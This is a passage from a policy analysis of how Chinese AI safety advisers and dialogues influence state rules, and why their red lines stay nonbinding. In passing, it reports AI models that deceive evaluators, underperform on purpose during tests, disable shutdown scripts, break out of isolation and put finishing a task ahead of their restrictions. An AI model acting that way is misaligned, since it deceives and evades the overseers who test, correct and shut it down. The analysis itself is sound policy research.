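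But response levels apply only after an event has begun, so they suit a break-in that officials can detect and stop much better than self-replication that nobody notices. The scientists in Beijing wanted to prevent the event itself, and a scale of responses can't replace their prohibition unless its top level includes a prohibition. Liu's objection is also more damaging to the Beijing list, which uses words like "unduly" and "substantially", than to Jiang's red lines, because both militaries know what a nuclear command system is.

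Liu's connection to the security ministry may help explain his preference for levels, though his argument should be judged on its merits. The minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". Security officials who see AI this way have a reason to prefer levels, which would leave them free to build powerful systems.

Xiao Qian focuses more on where the two countries can cooperate than on the form of the rules. She is deputy director of Fu's centre and a deputy head of Xue's institute, so she works with two signatories of the red lines. In an article for *Foreign Policy* on 31 August 2026, which Tsinghua University reprinted in English and Chinese, she proposed organising the official talks around three kinds of risk: misuse, malfunctions of advanced systems, and effects on society.

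She thought misuse offered the best chance of early results. The governments could list the kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. On malfunctions, she saw room for agreement on testing before release, incident reports and the classification of risks, and for a joint technical group that meets regularly. For emergencies, she would begin with a named contact in each relevant agency and build a fuller crisis mechanism later.

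Xiao also wrote that participants in IDAIS and other Track II dialogues were already discussing many of the technical questions about misuse, and that the remaining obstacles were "less technical than political". This is a documented link between IDAIS and advice on the official talks, from someone well placed to give it. But she mentions IDAIS as a place where experts talk and does not recommend any of its statements. Neither version of her article uses the term "red line". Her negative lists are the closest equivalent, and they would be voluntary limits on conduct.

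Her proposals are therefore closer to Liu's levels than to the list that her two superiors signed. Classifying risks and reporting incidents are the first steps towards a graded response, and neither requires a government to give up a model. She may privately prefer the scientists' red lines but have judged that Trump and Xi would not accept them.

Xiao, who works with both Fu and Xue, described an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI but governments have the power to act on it. She asked for "more systematic channels" between the two groups, so she apparently thinks the existing ones are not enough. She did not claim that experts were already guiding the negotiators.

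## What limits the transmission

Xue Lan can publish a warning in the *People's Daily*, and his committee can write principles for a ministry, but neither makes a company change a model. The dialogues mostly lose influence at that last step, where their wording would have to become a binding requirement for companies.

### Development comes first

In discussions of AI, Chinese scholars and policy advisers often quote a party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Sheehan cites it to explain why catching up with the United States remains a top priority even as worry about safety grows. The saying also affects how officials weigh proposals. If slow development endangers the country, a rule that delays a model harms security as well as costing money, so its supporters have to show that it prevents something worse. Supporters of a statement that only calls for human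 control don't have to show this, because the statement delays nothing.

A recent example is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the standards committee prepared under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. In one sentence of the principles, the drafters give development and safety equal weight and then call AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Yet their description of the dangers is much closer to the Beijing red lines than the one in version 1.0. They write that a model may deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities, and acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and they warn in the preface about AI that improves itself recursively. Version 1.0 covered neither deception nor self-improvement.

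The new wording could be a late success for the scientists, but the drafters cite industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation and entered real systems. The incidents of 2026 could explain the wording even without the dialogues. The wording also brought no new obligations. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

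The Chinese state does sometimes burden companies. Its new rules on AI companions forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or family members. But AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the final version dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to implement at scale. Regulators were strict about a harm that parents already complain about and relented where compliance would have been expensive for everyone. In contrast, the harm from self-replication is hypothetical, and developers would have to pay immediately for the tests that a red line would require. Legislators also avoided burdening developers when they added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. AI Safety in China describes the clause mainly as a policy signal, with no new binding obligations for developers.

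Giving priority to development need not always work against the advisers. Singer and colleagues expect that a major accident could quickly shift official attention from innovation back to risk, and a government that depends on AI for growth has a lot to lose from one. Nonbinding texts can also become binding. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis of version 3.0, describes a path from the framework to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to the way companies grade their own systems. The framework already has five risk levels that regulators could attach duties to. But at each step, companies and ministries have another chance to remove expensive requirements.

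### Many offices and no enforcer

The Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology have all shaped China's AI rules, and the National Development and Reform Commission has recently become more involved. Sheehan reported in 2024 that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance, and that creating a new body would take a lot of consensus-building. An adviser who persuades one ministry may therefore still need to persuade others.

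None of these bodies has the job of enforcing a red line. The Cyberspace Administration regulates services open to the public, but a model that copies itself inside a laboratory may never be offered to the public. The science ministry can issue ethical guidance, and the industry ministry wants its companies to grow. CnAISDA has no regulatory powers. If a developer's model crossed the red line on self-replication, several offices would probably want a report, but no published rule requires any of them to stop the developer.

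TC260's new working group on AI safety reflects the same division. According to AI Safety in China, its four vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response centre, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates information technology security. The police institute may care most about fraud, for example, and the emergency centre about network attacks, so a definition that suits all four is likely to be broad.

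This competition also gives the advisers more than one office to approach, and rival offices need experts to support their claims. The working group's chair is Zhou Bowen, the laboratory director who attended the Shanghai dialogue but did not sign its statement. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. That is close to what the scientists want, and Zhou has an official role in writing standards. OhmyNews also considers China's system more orderly than the American one, because the Cyberspace Administration directs the work and TC260 brought together 26 institutions to draft the framework. So the Chinese state can coordinate on AI, but so far it has coordinated on describing and grading risks.

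### Fu Ying's defence of open models

The Chinese signatories also speak for China, and Fu Ying's two roles are especially hard to separate. On 12 February 2025, around the time of CnAISDA's debut in Paris, she published an article in Hong Kong's English-language *South China Morning Post*. According to Singer and colleagues, she presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes and raised concerns about both current and future AI. She urged the leading AI powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry, though she admitted that "few can see much promise" in scientific collaboration while tensions last.

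She ended by defending open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Many of their leading developers are Chinese. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Beijing red lines with her, has warned that openly releasing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

The argument has some merit. Li Xiaojian, the head of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun, told Global Times (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*) that outsiders can examine open models more thoroughly than closed ones. His company had just tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found large safety improvements, but also cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. TC260 agrees with Fu that outsiders have trouble auditing the safeguards of closed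 models, but points out that people can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy.

For the dangers on the Beijing list, these weaknesses matter more than transparency does. If researchers discover that a closed model can help someone design a pathogen, its developer can block such requests or withdraw the model the same day. If the model is open, attackers also learn from the discovery which model file to keep. Transparency is most useful for flaws that people still have time to fix, which is why the Beijing signatories wanted governments to be able to stop the distribution of dangerous models.

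Fu's article probably weakened her message abroad. A foreign reader who sees a warning about catastrophe followed by a defence of open models, China's most successful kind of AI, may suspect that the warning is also meant to serve China. At home, she may have needed that defence to be heard. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks earlier, and its chief executive had been invited to meet both Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. Calling for limits on open models would have meant restricting the country's most admired AI company. The state has since committed itself further to open models. In September 2026 Xi proposed an "Open Source AI for All Initiative" to the BRICS group of large emerging economies, according to Sinocism's *Xi's India trip; US-China and AI; MSS head on AI*.

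There is no evidence that Fu would have written something different if she had been free to. Many Western researchers also defend open models, and she may agree with them. China Media Project, a critic of Chinese censorship, argues that the party's long-term goals for AI place serious constraints on individual companies and scientists. Fu's position is subject to those constraints, but that doesn't show what she thinks.

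Whatever her reasons, she largely exempted the models that Chinese companies are best known for, which made the warning easy for Beijing to accept. An adviser might not have to exempt them now. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published an analysis titled "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" and reported on a staged release of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

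### The fear of containment

Before the American and Chinese governments resumed AI talks in September 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Catherine Thorbecke, who describes the warning in The Korea Times, thinks Chinese officials genuinely fear this because the United States has used national security to justify blacklists and export controls. A state-affiliated social media account can signal what some officials think, but it does not set policy.

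Xi expressed a similar concern in a speech in Shanghai in July. He asked for AI to stay under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists foreign export controls, such as America's, among the inherent risks of AI, in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers. According to the framework, certain countries maliciously cut the global supply chain, which could leave China without chips and software.

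An adviser who brings home a proposal written with foreigners therefore has to show that it is not a trap. Some demands in the Beijing statement make this hard, especially the demand that market access depend on an international audit. An adviser who faces suspicion also has a reason to present the idea as Chinese or as coming from the United Nations. This may help the idea survive, but it also removes the evidence needed to trace it.

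The advisers can answer the containment argument by pointing out that a limit on what AI systems may be able to do binds the most capable developer first, which is usually an American company. If that company had to stop at a red line, Chinese developers would gain time to catch up. But this answer works only if Chinese officials can verify that the company has stopped. Otherwise, accepting the limit would mean trusting the country that restricts their access to chips.

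Beijing's suspicion has also softened before. Julian Gewirtz, who was responsible for China at the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials at first gave the Biden administration's proposal for AI talks "the cold shoulder", partly because they were unhappy about export controls, but later decided that talking had little downside. In September 2026, reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about American researchers' warnings of human extinction. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that spokesman Guo Jiakun said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He did not call the warnings a plot against China. Suspicion of containment doesn't stop Chinese officials from talking about loss of control, but it is a much stronger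 obstacle to anything foreigners would inspect.

### American barriers

The United States has put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to send it certain technology. The academy co-hosted the Beijing dialogue and belongs to CnAISDA. Western scientists can still talk to the academy's staff and sign statements with them, but a company or university may decide that joint work on testing models is not worth the legal risk. Singer and colleagues also mention proposed American legislation to restrict AI research with China, and a fear in Washington that technical cooperation would help China use AI for military purposes.

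This also weakens the advisers at home. Their strongest argument for a burdensome rule is that other countries would adopt it too. American politicians have made that hard to believe, and a Chinese official who opposes a red line can quote them. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and rejected calls to slow the most advanced development.

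American policy is less uniform than those remarks suggest. Dylan Welch notes in the same article that the Trump administration has set up a review of advanced models before release, voluntary at least in name. Other countries have been more willing to work with the Chinese institutions. Singapore and the Beijing Academy of AI have jointly tested models for weaknesses, and Britain's institute has contacted Chinese organisations. Such projects can maintain technical ties, but an agreement with Singapore would not reassure Beijing about what American companies are building.

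Countries that distrust each other can still cooperate in some ways. Sheehan recalls that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, because it was safer if both sides had it. He adds that nothing comparable exists for AI yet. A reliable test for self-replication might qualify, if it revealed nothing about how to build a better model.

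### A small and ageing group

Most of the access described so far belongs to a few people. Singer and colleagues profile four who were involved in building CnAISDA: Andrew Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi. Yao was born in 1946 and Fu in 1953. If the State Council applies the same age limit of 70 to its counsellors as Inner Mongolia does, Xue can't keep his seat as a counsellor indefinitely. Their successors may take over an institute or a committee chair, but they won't inherit personal ties such as Yao's letter from Xi or Fu's old colleagues at the Foreign Ministry.

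Younger people also struggle to build careers in the field. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, a former Beijing resident describes meeting many talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but found few places to do so outside "an underfunded PhD track" and a handful of other posts. Independent safety organisations have "basically no money". China has 539 billionaires by *Forbes*'s count, but its Charity Law puts charitable work under the party's leadership, and the government wants donors to support services it has approved rather than set their own agenda. The writer considers the lack of money a bigger obstacle than ideology. This shortage also leaves the government to lead on safety work, so the next generation of advisers may depend on the state for their salaries as well as their access.

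Technical safety research is in better shape. Zhou's appointment at TC260 also shows that someone outside the four can reach an important position. But ministers would not necessarily consult a researcher who can test a model for deception. If Yao, Xue and Fu retired soon, China would probably have more people who understand the red lines than it did in 2024, but fewer who could take them to the leadership.

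### What developers publish and what they must prove

If the advisers had overcome these obstacles, the effect should be visible in what Chinese developers do. Two counts, from different organisations, give an idea of how much these developers publish about safety. One is Concordia AI's, from its 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China, as cited by Thorbecke.

| What was counted | Result | What it leaves open |
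|---|---|---|
| Leading developers that reported safety results with any release in the past year (Concordia AI) | 5 of 10 | How many releases, and which dangers they tested for |
| Releases from 2021 to September 2026 with a safety result for that specific model (SemiAnalysis) | 31 of 857 | Private tests; how many of the models were advanced enough to matter |
| The same, with the result available at or before launch (SemiAnalysis) | 9 of 857 | The same |
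| Frontier text models from major developers with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together (SemiAnalysis) | None | Tests of only one or two of these risks |

Five in ten and 31 in 857 (3.6 per cent) are compatible, because the first figure counts companies and the second counts models. A company that publishes results for one important model and none for fifty others would count as a success in the first row and mostly as a failure in the second, so Concordia AI's figure is the more generous. SemiAnalysis's figure is harsh because it goes back to 2021 and includes models that nobody would expect to be tested for biological weapons, but it also accepts results on toxicity or privacy, which have nothing to do with the red lines.

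The last row is the most relevant to the Beijing statement. The nine companies that SemiAnalysis studied include Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, and ByteDance. Zhipu's head and ByteDance's head of research signed the red lines in 2024, but more than two years later neither company had published a full set of tests for a frontier text model. They may have run tests privately. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of internal safety tests. Since 2025 companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Chinese regulators could therefore know much more than outsiders.

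Companies do not always choose what to keep secret. Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases, where the government decides what appears.

Outsiders have begun to fill some of the gap. Concordia AI monitors models from 15 developers around the world for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that developers' own assessments lack standard methods and independent verification. By August 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that several models had crossed a key threshold, but it is not a regulator and cannot require developers to stop when their models do so.

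In 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for its own safety tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company with a dangerous model could choose not to register. Earlier results also covered less than the programme was designed to test. CAICT's benchmark includes a test called "Appeal for power", which sounds close to the red line on power seeking, but a May 2025 update reported only how often models make things up, as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out.

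No published Chinese rule requires a developer to show that its model does not cross a red line. SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to prove safety before release, but a developer in China can still release a model without publishing any evidence about self-replication or weapons.

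Foreign companies offer only a partial contrast. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one Chinese company (DeepSeek), one American company (xAI) and one European company (Mistral). Its reviewers called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". Chinese politics therefore can't fully explain poor disclosure by Chinese companies, since ordinary commercial pressure would produce some of it anywhere.

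### A seat abroad or weight at home

Singer and colleagues think Beijing backs CnAISDA mainly for a place in global discussions. If they are right, the 2023 Bletchley summit is a precedent. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and that signing the summit's declaration kept their place without creating any new requirement. On this view, the advisers are useful to Beijing only in dealing with foreigners, who trust them. The World Internet Conference, which China hosted in November 2025, fits this view. According to AI Safety in China, experts there discussed the risks of the most advanced AI, but the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

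The opposing argument is that a state can't easily keep the two audiences apart. A government that sends experts to speak about catastrophic risks gives them a title, invitations and a reason to ask ministries for information. Singer and colleagues also point out that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. These were a voluntary Chinese counterpart to the Seoul promises.

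The leadership's motive matters less here than the first view implies. Even if Beijing wanted only a seat in international AI talks, Xi spoke about loss of control to a large audience in Shanghai in July 2026, and two months later TC260 described models that deceive their testers. The advisers can't confidently be credited with these changes, because that summer's accidents would have alarmed officials anyway. But when officials became alarmed, people with foreign contacts and the terms to describe the problem were already available.

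Support for their role in international discussions seems to have given the advisers some influence over how the Chinese state describes AI risk, but there is little sign that it helps them impose burdens on companies. The talks with the United States could change that. If an American delegation asks how China tests its models for self-replication before release, He Lifeng's officials will need an answer, and the members of CnAISDA are the obvious people to provide it. At present they could describe CAICT's tests, but they would have to add that companies aren't required to take them.
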